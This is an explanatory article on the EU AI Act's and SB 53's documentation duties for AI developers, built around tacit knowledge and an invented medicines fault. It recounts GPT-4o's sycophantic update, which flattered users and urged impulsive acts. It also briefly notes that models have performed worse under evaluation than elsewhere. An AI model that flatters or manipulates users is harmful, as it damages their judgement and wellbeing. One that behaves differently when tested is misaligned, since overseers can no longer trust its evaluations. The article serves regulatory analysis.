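# Documentation duties for AI developers and what regulators can learn from them

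## Tacit knowledge and what a regulator needs to know about a model

Documentation duties for AI developers are legal rules that require a company to record how it built, tested and safeguarded an AI model, and to show that record to a public authority or the public. The most important ones are in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. The AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. It adds safety duties for the most capable of these, which it calls models with systemic risk. SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, roughly the largest and most advanced ones. Providers send their EU records mainly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, while SB 53 requires developers to make much of their material public.

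A regulator who reads a developer's documentation is trying to understand a model from what its makers wrote about it. How well that works depends on how much of their knowledge they wrote down. A large part of what they leave out is tacit knowledge, which is what a skilled person knows and uses but has not put into words, and perhaps could not. Every skilled trade has some, but it is harder to tell whether AI developers' tacit knowledge includes what a regulator most needs to know. That depends on how a company trains a model.

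### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that together turn one piece of text into another. During training, software rather than people sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time to bring the model's output closer to some target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes building a model as a series of stages that overlap in practice.

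Developers start by collecting text, images and other material from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out some of the harmful content. They also have to choose the data mix, such as the proportion of computer code to conversation or of Polish to English. Next, during pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, typically by predicting the next word of a text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a team can hardly repeat pretraining with another mix just to see what would change. It has to rely on smaller trial runs and on what its members remember from earlier models.

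Much of the model's behaviour towards users takes shape after that, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how in unusually plain terms. In fine-tuning, engineers train the base model further on answers they consider ideal, some written by people and some by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, reward signals score each answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether users like it. The choice of signals and their weights shape the model's final behaviour, and OpenAI says each signal "has its quirks".

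Developers usually alternate between training and testing a model until the results satisfy them. They evaluate it by running standard test sets, asking testers to try to provoke dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and trying it with a small share of users. On release, they combine the model with filters, an interface and other software, and they keep monitoring and adjusting it afterwards.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, shows how much depends on judgement during development. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model became sycophantic, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively.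 Test scores and a user trial had generally looked good before launch, but some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI weighed that impression against the test and trial results, launched the update, and began to withdraw it four days later.

This is easier to see in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that weird models are common in development, that it can be very hard to say exactly what is off about one, and that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check. A developer that held back every model that seemed odd to someone might release very little. A record from launch day would have included the good scores, but it is less clear what it would have included about the testers, because they had little to report beyond a feeling.

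### Polanyi, Collins and three kinds of tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up tacit knowledge in the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how they do it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that the phrase leaves open in what sense we cannot tell the rest. We might be able to tell all of it, but not all at once, or some of it might be impossible to put into words. The difference matters to a regulator because a longer form would draw out the first kind of knowledge but not the second.

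The sociologist Harry Collins began studying tacit knowledge in the 1970s, when he examined how laboratories learned to build a new kind of laser. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he sorts it into relational, somatic and collective, according to the obstacle to making it explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated only because someone is keeping a secret or because of what Collins calls "mismatched saliences", where the person who knows a thing doesn't realise that the other person needs it. In model training, an engineer might remember that the team threw out a batch of forum posts halfway through because the model had started to pick up their tone. A form about which data sources the developer used won't reveal this, and an engineer who fills it in honestly may not think to mention it, but a direct question about discarded data would bring it up.

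Somatic tacit knowledge sits in a person's body and brain. The standard example is riding a bicycle. Riders keep their balance without being able to say how, although Polanyi had a formula for it: the radius of the correcting curve should be proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of imbalance. No human rides by that formula, though Collins thinks a robot with fast enough reactions might. Model training involves little bodily skill, so the concept fits it less well. The closest equivalent is probably trained perception, as when an engineer scrolls through a few dozen outputs, or looks at the shape of a training curve, and can tell that a run is going wrong before being able to say why. Researchers can in principle make such knowledge explicit and turn it into a procedure. OpenAI did a little of this after the GPT-4o episode, when it began adding sycophancy tests to its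 release process, so that software could measure something the testers had only partly sensed.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but people who share the standard must still judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and be acceptable. AI developers constantly face such judgements, such as when a warm answer becomes flattery, or how many harmless questions a model may refuse in order to refuse the harmful ones. OpenAI says that its testers have "internalized" the Model Spec, its written statement of how its models should behave, but it still describes part of their work as "judgment and taste". Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning by small steps from what people know now.

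Collins also stresses that the three kinds mostly occur together and that they feel alike to an outsider, because in each case the outsider gets the knowledge by spending time with the person who has it. A regulator reading the files cannot tell whether a gap comes from a secret, an oversight or a judgement that nobody could have written out, but each needs a different remedy. A legal demand may bring out a secret and a well-aimed question may repair an oversight, but to acquire a shared standard of judgement the regulator probably has to employ people who have worked on models themselves.

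*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects to Collins's view that know-how becomes less tacit once anyone has explained or mechanised the task. On that view, a bicycle-riding robot changes the status of what a human cyclist knows. The article argues that Collins describes the task and loses sight of the knower. The objection seems fair, and it matters here because engineers may not know why their training choice succeeded, even if someone could in principle work it out. The article also returns to the laser builders, some of whom copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without knowing that its length mattered, and doubts whether anyone had knowledge of the lead at all. AI teams plausibly carry settings over from one model to the next in the same way. Where they do, the team has no unrecorded knowledge of those settings for a regulator to extract.

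### Defect, cause and fix

How much any of this matters depends on what the regulator wants to find out. Take an invented case. A developer releases a chat model, and users in Poland notice that it approves of dangerous combinations of medicines. When they ask in English, the same model warns them. (The pattern is realistic enough: Bengio and colleagues mention that safeguards sometimes fail when a user writes in a language that is uncommon in the training data.)

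To decide whether the model is defective, the regulator needs a standard and a test. It can put 500 questions about medicines to the model in each language and have pharmacists mark the answers. If the model misses 40 percent of the dangerous combinations in Polish and 3 percent in English, the regulator can conclude that the model is defective without knowing anything about its training. However, Bengio and colleagues report that test results before release often fail to predict behaviour in real use, and that in experiments models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. These are measurement problems, which an outsider with access to the model can work on.

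The defect could have several causes. The pretraining data may have held very little Polish medical text, or the people who rated Polish answers during training may have preferred short and friendly ones. Or a reward signal for brevity may have removed the warnings in every language, and a separate set of English safety examples restored them only in English. The 500 answers would look the same in each case. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes this difficulty in court cases and calls it model multiplicity, meaning that many explanations may produce the same outputs and only some of them bear on liability. To tell the causes apart, an investigator would want a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. If that copy gives the warnings in Polish, the pretraining data is probably not the cause, and the next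 step is to repeat the reinforcement learning without the suspect signal. An engineer who had seen a brevity signal do this before might guess the cause in a minute.

The developer needs a fix that works without causing new harm. It could add Polish safety examples, but the model might then refuse to discuss even aspirin. It could give the brevity signal less weight, but that would change answers in every language and on every subject. It could filter what users see, but that would only hide the fault, which would remain in the model and carry over to the next product built on it. To choose well, the developer has to predict the effects of a change that nobody has yet made to this particular model.

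Diagnostic knowledge is the knowledge needed to trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause and predict what a given fix would change. Without it, a regulator can often still decide whether a model meets a legal standard, but will find it hard to tell the developer what to change in the model or its training. The regulator can instead order a result, such as that Polish users get the warnings, and leave the method to the company, in which case the diagnostic knowledge can stay with the company.

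Even developers sometimes learn too late what a regulator would need to know about a model. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. The mentions were easy to count, and *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, in The Decoder, reports that those of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after that model's launch. The cause was a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. The habit then spread to other modes because, as OpenAI explains in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, later training can reinforce a rewarded tic when developers reuse the outputs as training material. The company retired the personality, removed the signal and filtered creature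 words out of the training data. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the root cause. It picked up the habit too, and OpenAI added a written instruction to curb it. The company found the cause too late for GPT-5.5 even though it had access to the reward signals, the training data and its own engineers.

### What a record can stand in for

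Cen and colleagues studied American and Canadian lawsuits over AI and other automated systems to learn why the people who bring them so often fail to get the evidence they need. They found seven sources of asymmetry between the company that controls a system and the party that challenges it. The right-hand column below applies each to the invented medicines case.

| Source of asymmetry | What it covers | What it would give an investigator of the medicine fault |
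|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, internal activations, outputs, or an interface for sending questions | The means to ask the same question in both languages thousands of times |
| Data | Pretraining, fine-tuning, human-feedback and benchmark data | The amount of Polish medical text and the number of Polish safety examples |
| Documentation | Design decisions and organisational knowledge | The team's reasons for weighting the reward signals as it did |
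| Logs and operational traces | The system's behaviour and use after release | The number of users who received dangerous advice |
| Expertise | Specialised skill in building and testing models | A sense of which suspected cause to test first |
| Compute | Processing power for large tests or for retraining | A repeat of the reinforcement learning without the suspect signal |
| Infrastructure | Software tools for development and analysis | A way to run and compare such repeats without writing the tools first |

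The record that a law requires belongs in the row for documentation. It may describe the data and report the tests, but a description of a data set doesn't let anyone search it. Cen and colleagues discuss a case in which documentation was not enough, that of FST, a program for analysing DNA evidence in criminal trials. After a court ordered the release of its source code, an audit found that the program left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA. Nobody could have seen this design choice from the documentation or the published method, and it turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings where a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, another DNA program. In one of the 21, a California appeals court reasoned that patents and published articles about the method weakened the case for seeing the code. Cen and colleagues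 answer that a method describes a whole class of possible systems, and that the harm may lie in a detail of the one in use. Their argument is stronger for AI models, since nearly identical training procedures can yield different models. Access to a model achieves little, however, without the expertise, compute and tools to experiment on it, because nobody can find a fault by reading billions of weights the way an expert could read FST's source code.

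Cen and colleagues also argue that different forms of access can often replace one another. They say a party with limited access to a model may make up part of the loss with richer documents, provided it also has enough compute and infrastructure to run systematic tests and check what the documents say. This is encouraging for a regulator, but it also needs expertise from the start to frame a precise request. Cen and colleagues are writing about private litigation, and an authority with legal powers to demand documents is in a better position than a plaintiff, but it still has to know that there is something to demand. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that arises when a company uses a model only internally. The regulator needs facts such as the training compute and the model's capabilities to establish that the law applies, but it cannot compel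 anyone to supply those facts until the law applies.

Bengio and colleagues write that developers know what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model performed on internal evaluations. Much of this remains undisclosed. They grant that companies have legitimate reasons for withholding it, such as intellectual property and security, but add that withholding it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Leading companies have more capable systems in-house than those they offer to the public, and few outsiders could afford to train a comparable model to check a developer's claims.

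Most of that list is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, so a law can require developers to disclose it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish it from gaps in scientific understanding, which developers share with everyone else. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, and developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge when they train a new model. A company could disclose everything it knows about the Polish answers, and the cause might still be unknown. Bengio and colleagues say the new transparency and incident-reporting rules may give policymakers more relevant information, but are too recent for anyone to know how useful they are in practice.

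### When the duties began

- **2 August 2025.** The AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply, with special rules for models already on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of official questions and answers, lists them. Providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, supply information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.
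- **1 January 2026.** SB 53 took effect in California.
- **2 August 2026.** The Commission's powers to enforce the EU obligations began, fines included, a year after the obligations themselves.

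## What the EU's technical documentation records

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to write two descriptions of it. The first, called the technical documentation, is for the AI Office and the national authorities that apply the Act in each member state. The second is for downstream providers, which are firms that build the model into their own products, such as a pharmacy chain that puts a chatbot on its website. The two overlap a good deal, but the technical documentation includes much more about how the provider trained the model.

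### Who writes what, and when

The technical documentation has to cover the model's training and testing and the results of its evaluation, and to contain at least the items in Annex XI. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sums these up as the architecture, the training process, the data for training, testing and validation, the computing power and the energy consumption. (A second section of the annex adds items for models with systemic risk, which belong to the Code of Practice's chapter on safety.)

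Annex XII lists the minimum information that a model's provider must document for downstream providers. Its eleven items include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, number of parameters (also called weights), maximum input size, and licence. The only information it requires about how the provider made the model is the type and origin of the data and the methods of curating it. More broadly, Article 53 requires the documentation to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

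Providers must offer the downstream documentation without being asked, but the authorities receive theirs only on request. A provider could therefore keep complete and accurate documentation for years without any official reading it. National authorities usually make their requests through the AI Office, typically because they are examining a high-risk product that one firm has built on another firm's model.

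Article 53 sets no deadline or retention period, but the transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by a working group led by Oliver and Bommasani, sets both. Signatories promise to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and to answer downstream providers' further questions within 14 days except in unusual circumstances. The AI Office sets a deadline in each formal request. It first used this power in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

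These promises bind only the companies that made them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to convince the Commission by other means that its documentation is adequate. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to document models that were on the market before August 2025.

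The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then it documents only what it changed. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In the medicines example, a firm could have caused the Polish fault with fine-tuning that used less than one percent of the original compute, and it would not have had to give the AI Office any technical documentation of the change.

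The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The main changes concern matters other than documentation, such as the later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and larger enforcement role for the AI Office that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) mentions. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, uses labels to mark new and amended passages. This article has no such labels, so its documentation duties are still the ones legislators adopted in 2024.

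### The open-source exception

Developers don't have to produce either set of documentation for a model released under a free and open-source licence if they publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

The exception is reasonable if documentation mainly serves to tell people what a model is and does, because anyone can download an open model and try it. It works less well if regulators need to find the causes of a model's behaviour. A regulator could test the medicines model from its published weights, but the developer need not publish the copy from before reinforcement learning or say which reward signals it used. Under the exception, it need not document those signals for the AI Office either.

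The documentation of open models shows what developers write when few rules compel them. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and data, along with discussions and records of changes, up to September 2026. They found just over 1,500 items that mentioned the AI Act. Most statements about compliance concerned who was responsible for it, and few explained how anyone had achieved it. Some developers wrote that the Act did not apply because their model was not general-purpose. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also cite an earlier study that scored 100 model descriptions against the Act's documentation list for high-risk systems. The descriptions usually included technical details, but information on safety and interpretability was largely missing.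 This suggests that developers find architecture easier to write about than behaviour, though it is not good evidence about OpenAI or Google, whose technical documentation is confidential and prepared with lawyers' help.

### The Model Documentation Form, field by field

The Code's *Model Documentation Form* puts the items from both annexes into one template. Signatories may use another format if they record the same information. Crosses beside each field show which of the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers may receive the answer.

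The opening fields identify the model, giving the provider's legal name, the model's name and versions, its release dates and the names of any models it builds on. Another field holds evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Altering the file changes the code, so the AI Office can use the hash to confirm that the copy it is testing is the one the provider described.

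The form allots 20 words to the architecture and gives the example "a transformer architecture", which describes almost every large language model. The provider gives the AI Office the number of parameters to two significant figures. National authorities and downstream providers see only which of eight ranges the number falls in, and the highest range is anything above a trillion. Further fields cover distribution, licences and use. The 200 words on intended or prohibited uses help a regulator to judge a model, because they set out part of what the provider has promised. If the provider of the medicines model had prohibited medical use, the regulator would have to decide whether that prohibition was enough.

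The recommended length for the description of the training process is 400 words. The provider describes the stages and techniques, the key design choices, the assumptions, what the model is "designed to optimise for" and the relevance of different parameters. The form's 78-word sample answer describes a model that starts with random weights, learns to predict the next word in one pass over a large body of text, and then goes ten times through a set of human preferences to become more useful. That description would fit the medicines model whichever of the suspected causes was the real one. A provider that used all 400 words could name each stage and say what the main reward signals measured. But if there were 40 signals, giving each one ten words would use the full 400.

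Data takes up eight fields and about half of the recommended length of the prose that goes to the AI Office, roughly 1,400 of 2,700 words. The provider ticks boxes for the type and origin of the data, gives its size, and describes how it obtained, selected and processed the material. The recommended length is 400 words for how the provider detects unsuitable sources, such as illegal content, 200 for bias, and 200 for the scope of the data, including subjects, regions and languages. The scope answer might mention both Polish and healthcare, but it is unlikely to give the amount of Polish text about healthcare, which an investigator of the medicines fault would want.

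The last fields cover computing power and energy. Providers give the AI Office the amount of training computation to two significant figures, and give national authorities the order of magnitude. The amount matters mostly for classification, since a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is normally classed as having systemic risk. Providers also report the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours, and a separate benchmark for the computation needed to run the model. Article 53 empowers the Commission to prescribe how providers measure these things. Where it has not done so, each provider describes its own method, so the figures may not be comparable.

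The form has no field for test results, although Article 53 lists evaluation results among the contents of the technical documentation. The data fields cover the material used for testing but not the scores. Providers of the most capable models report evaluations under the safety chapter. For other general-purpose models, the AI Office would have to request the results separately, which it can do because the Code also obliges signatories to supply "any additional information" the office needs.

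The table sorts the fields by their main use to someone investigating a fault. Some could go in more than one group.

| Main use | Field | Recommended length or precision | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the model | Provider, model name, release dates, models it builds on | Names and dates | All three |
| Identify the model | Authenticity | Hash or web address | AI Office, national authorities |
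| Identify the model | Architecture | 20 words | All three |
| Identify the model | Number of parameters | Two significant figures, or a range | Figure to AI Office; range to the others |
| Identify the model | Types of input and output | Tick boxes | All three |
| Identify the model | Distribution and licence | Lists and links | All three, in different detail |
| Identify the model | Acceptable and intended uses, suitable products | Link to the policy; 200 and 300 words | All three |
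| Identify the model | Means of integration, hardware, software | 100 words each | Downstream providers |
| Identify the model | Training time and computation | Figures, or ranges and orders of magnitude | Figures to AI Office; the rest to national authorities |
| Identify the model | Energy, and computation for running the model | Two significant figures | AI Office, national authorities |
| Find a cause | Design of the model | 100 words | AI Office, national authorities |
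| Find a cause | Training process | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Find a cause | Type and origin of data | Tick boxes | All three |
| Find a cause | Selection of data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Find a cause | Amount of data | Two significant figures, or one | Two to AI Office; one to national authorities |
| Find a cause | Scope of data | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
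| Find a cause | Processing of data | 300 words | All three |
| Find a cause | Checks for unsuitable data and for bias | 400 and 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Choose a fix | Decision rationale | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |

The fields in the middle group can help an investigator decide where to look. If the 400 words on training mention a reward for brevity, the AI Office has a possible cause in the medicines case and can ask about it. Confirming that cause would still require experiments on the model. Only the decision rationale is likely to help in choosing a fix, because it may include what the developer learned about the alternatives.

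### Rationale and assumptions

Annex XI requires providers to include the rationale and assumptions behind their key design choices. Of the documentation duties, this one comes closest to covering tacit knowledge, because often only the people who made a choice know the reasons for it. The form spreads the requirement over three fields. The 100-word field on model design and the 400-word field on training both cover rationale or assumptions in passing, and the 200-word field on decision rationale covers "how and why key design choices were made in model training".

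Two invented answers from the provider of the medicines model show how much room this leaves. The merely formal one would be:

> We chose our training methods and reward signals to balance helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The choices reflect current industry practice, our experience with earlier models and extensive internal testing.

It may well be true, and nobody could use it. An adequate answer might be:

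> Users found our last model long-winded, so we added a reward for short answers. We tried three weights on a smaller model. The highest removed warnings from about a tenth of medical answers, and we chose the middle one. We then added 20,000 English safety examples to restore any lost warnings and assumed the effect would carry over to other languages. We checked this in French and Spanish but not in Polish.

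An investigator who read this would immediately suspect the brevity reward and the English-only examples. They would also know something about possible fixes, because the provider has already tried other weights, at least on a smaller model. They could check the statements too, since the trial runs should have left results.

The answer is 73 words long, so the recommended length leaves room for two or three decisions of this kind, and a provider is free to write more. But training a model involves far more than three decisions, and the provider picks the ones it considers key. Before the goblins appeared, hardly anyone at OpenAI would have put the "Nerdy" reward signal on that list. This is Collins's problem of mismatched saliences again, except that here the developer doesn't know what will matter either.

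Assumptions are harder to record than reasons, because a team has to notice an assumption before it can write it down. A team might expect English safety examples to work in Polish, for instance, without realizing that this is an assumption. If the team carried a setting over from the previous model, the honest rationale is "we kept it because it had worked". That looks like a poor answer on a form, but it is useful because the regulator then knows there is no hidden reason to ask for.

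Providers also have a motive to stay vague. The sentence about Polish is the most valuable one in the adequate answer, and also the one a company lawyer would most like to delete. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. The formal answer above is neither incorrect nor obviously misleading, so the office would have to argue that it was incomplete. The terms "key" and "general description" are loose enough for the provider to dispute that.

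### How the form changed in drafting

The form first appeared in March 2025 in Oliver and Bommasani's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which proposed it as a convenience for signatories. Several things had changed by July.

| Subject | March 2025 draft | July 2025 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | 200 words, plus a separate field on the relevance of different parameters | 400 words for both |
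| Decision rationale | 200 words | 200 words |
| Models that the model builds on | Names, with a copy of or link to their documentation where accessible | Names |
| Harmful and personal data | Two fields, of 300 and 200 words | One field, of 400 words |
| Scope and processing of data | Training data | Training, testing and validation data |
| Computation, training time, amount of data | One level of precision | Coarser versions added for national authorities |
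| Extra items for models with systemic risk | In the form | In the safety chapter |
| Retention of earlier versions | Ten years after withdrawal from the market | Ten years after placing on the market |
| Further information for downstream providers | "In a timely manner" | Normally within 14 days |

Not all the changes favour the providers. Downstream firms gained a deadline, and the account of training may now be twice as long, though it has to cover more. Other changes make it harder to trace a fault. A model can inherit a defect from the one it builds on, and under the draft an investigator could have traced it from one model's documentation to the next. Under the final text, the investigator gets only the name of the earlier model and must ask its provider for more. The shorter retention period matters for models that stay in use. If a provider sold a model from 2026 to 2032, it would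 have had to keep the documentation until 2042 under the draft, but only until 2036 under the final text, four years after the last sale.

The draft's items for models with systemic risk included a detailed description of adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. Neither the draft nor the final form has a comparable item for other general-purpose models. Providers of those other models cover fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the same 400 words as the rest of training.

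### Burden and trade secrets

Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* calls the duties under the Code extensive and warns that the Code's guidelines for compliance and audit structures may conflict with how companies already divide responsibility. This criticism covers all three chapters, although the safety chapter is far more demanding than the transparency chapter. The Commission replies, as quoted by Paul, Weiss, that the Code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". It adds that signing should mean less administrative work than proving compliance some other way. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, helped draft the Code and signed it, and its *A Signature and a Stance* praises the Code's proportionality and its transparency towards downstream providers and public authorities.

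The argument that the form is too burdensome seems weak for large developers. Writing some 2,700 words of prose and a page of figures adds very little to the work of developing a leading model. Most of the effort goes into collecting the facts from different teams and keeping them current, and a well-run developer would want to do much of that anyway. The argument is stronger for a small company just above the compute threshold. It also counts against lengthening the form, because longer answers take up the time of the engineers who know most about the model.

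Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because the details most useful for tracing a fault, such as the data mix and the weights of the reward signals, are also the ones a competitor would most want. The drafters therefore restricted what each recipient sees. Downstream providers get neither the account of the training process nor the rationale, and national authorities get several figures only in rounded form. The AI Office must give a legal basis and a purpose for each request and ask only for what it strictly needs. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to keep the information confidential and protect it against cyberattack.

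These safeguards remove most of the reason to object to telling the AI Office, although a company may still fear a leak. They also weaken the case for keeping the fields so general. If only officials bound by confidentiality will read the decision rationale, protecting secrets is not a good reason to limit it to 200 words.

Downstream providers suffer most from what the form leaves out. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that welcomed the form, points out that they need the information both to build on a model and to meet their own obligations. The pharmacy chain with the Polish chatbot would learn where the training data came from and how the provider processed it, but nothing about a reward for brevity. It could ask for more, arguing that it needs to understand the model's limitations, and the provider could refuse by invoking trade secrets. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation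 in the EU* (2026) explains that a downstream firm that suspects a breach of Article 53 can then complain to the Commission. The chain would first have to notice that the warnings were missing in Polish, which it would probably learn from its customers.

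## What the EU's safety reports on the most capable models record

A provider of a model with systemic risk must write everything that Article 53 requires. Section 2 of Annex XI also adds three detailed descriptions to the technical documentation. They cover how the provider evaluated the model and with what results, how it carried out adversarial testing and adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together. Under Article 55, the provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

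*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns these duties into a series of documents, each of which depends on the one before it. A reader who wants to know why a provider released a model therefore has to start with the provider's general rules.

### The chain of documents

| Document | Contents | When the AI Office receives it | What the public receives |
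|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | The provider's rules for testing its models and deciding which risks to accept | Within five business days of internal approval | A summary, if the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | The argument for releasing a particular model, with the evidence | By the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 business days later | A summary, on the same condition |
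| Model Report update | The revised assessment and a log of what changed and why | Within five business days of internal approval | A summary, on the same condition |
| Records under Measure 10.1 | Detailed descriptions of the architecture, integration, evaluations and safety measures | On request | Nothing |

In the framework, a provider sets out when it will run quick tests during development, how much risk it will accept, and what safeguards it will need as its models become more capable. It does this mostly through systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. For each risk, the provider must define at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

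The framework also describes who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This can help the AI Office find the right person to question. If the office wants tacit knowledge, that may be more useful than another page of description.

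A company may have more than one such document. OpenAI has had its Preparedness Framework since 2023. According to Infobae's *Desde las marcas de agua hasta la ciberdefensa* (2026), a separate governance framework describes how the company adapts its practices to new legal requirements, including the Code.

The records under Measure 10.1, which a provider keeps for at least ten years after release, come closest to the items in Annex XI, but they cover alignment and fine-tuning only where these serve as safety mitigations, whereas the annex mentions them in general. This matters for finding causes, because a reward for brevity isn't a safety mitigation and so falls outside the measure. If the provider of the medicines model described that reward at all, it would probably do so in the 400 words on training in the Model Documentation Form, or in the equally general account in the Model Report.

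Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing certain methods. They need not collect these in one place until the AI Office asks. This saves a lot of paperwork, but a provider that reconstructs its reasons two years later will depend on old messages, meeting notes and the memories of remaining staff. In a passage on incidents, Samwald and colleagues warn that relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten.

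### Signatories and non-signatories

All the Code's signatories, including xAI, accepted this chapter, but most of them probably don't need it yet. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties on systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives four examples of models with systemic risk. The models are now old, but their developers, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, have all signed.

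TechInformed reported that Meta did not sign the Code, called it too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path". It also reported that no Chinese companies were among the early signatories.

Companies that don't sign the Code have the same duties under the Act. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026), a brief from the research organisation GovAI, quotes Commission guidelines under which these companies should explain how their own measures ensure compliance. One way to do so is a gap analysis, which compares those measures with the ones in the Code, so the Code serves as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. The AI Office would still need test results and reasoning to decide whether any differences matter. For signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

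### What goes into a Model Report

A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Model Reports as "basically system cards" for the AI Office. System cards are the reports on testing and safety that developers publish with new models. Model Reports differ in that Commitment 7 of the Code prescribes their contents and the AI Office receives them without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires.

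Measure 7.1 requires the provider to describe the model's architecture, what the model can do and tends to do, how people use it, and which versions exist. The provider must also explain how the training method and data differ from those of its other models. This may be the most helpful information for tracing a fault. If the previous model gave the warnings in Polish, the cause is probably among these differences. However, the description only has to be "high-level", so a provider might write little more than that it improved its reinforcement learning. The measure also requires a model specification, which states how the provider intends the model to behave.

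In the central part of the document, set out in Measure 7.2, the provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The provider also describes how it decided to proceed and whether anyone outside the company influenced that decision.

Some providers may want to argue that a risk is acceptable because a competitor has already released something as dangerous. Signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses for these cases with the AI Office in July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the office wants them used only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Readers should check whether a provider relies on such a clause, since it may mean the provider is proceeding despite a high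 risk.

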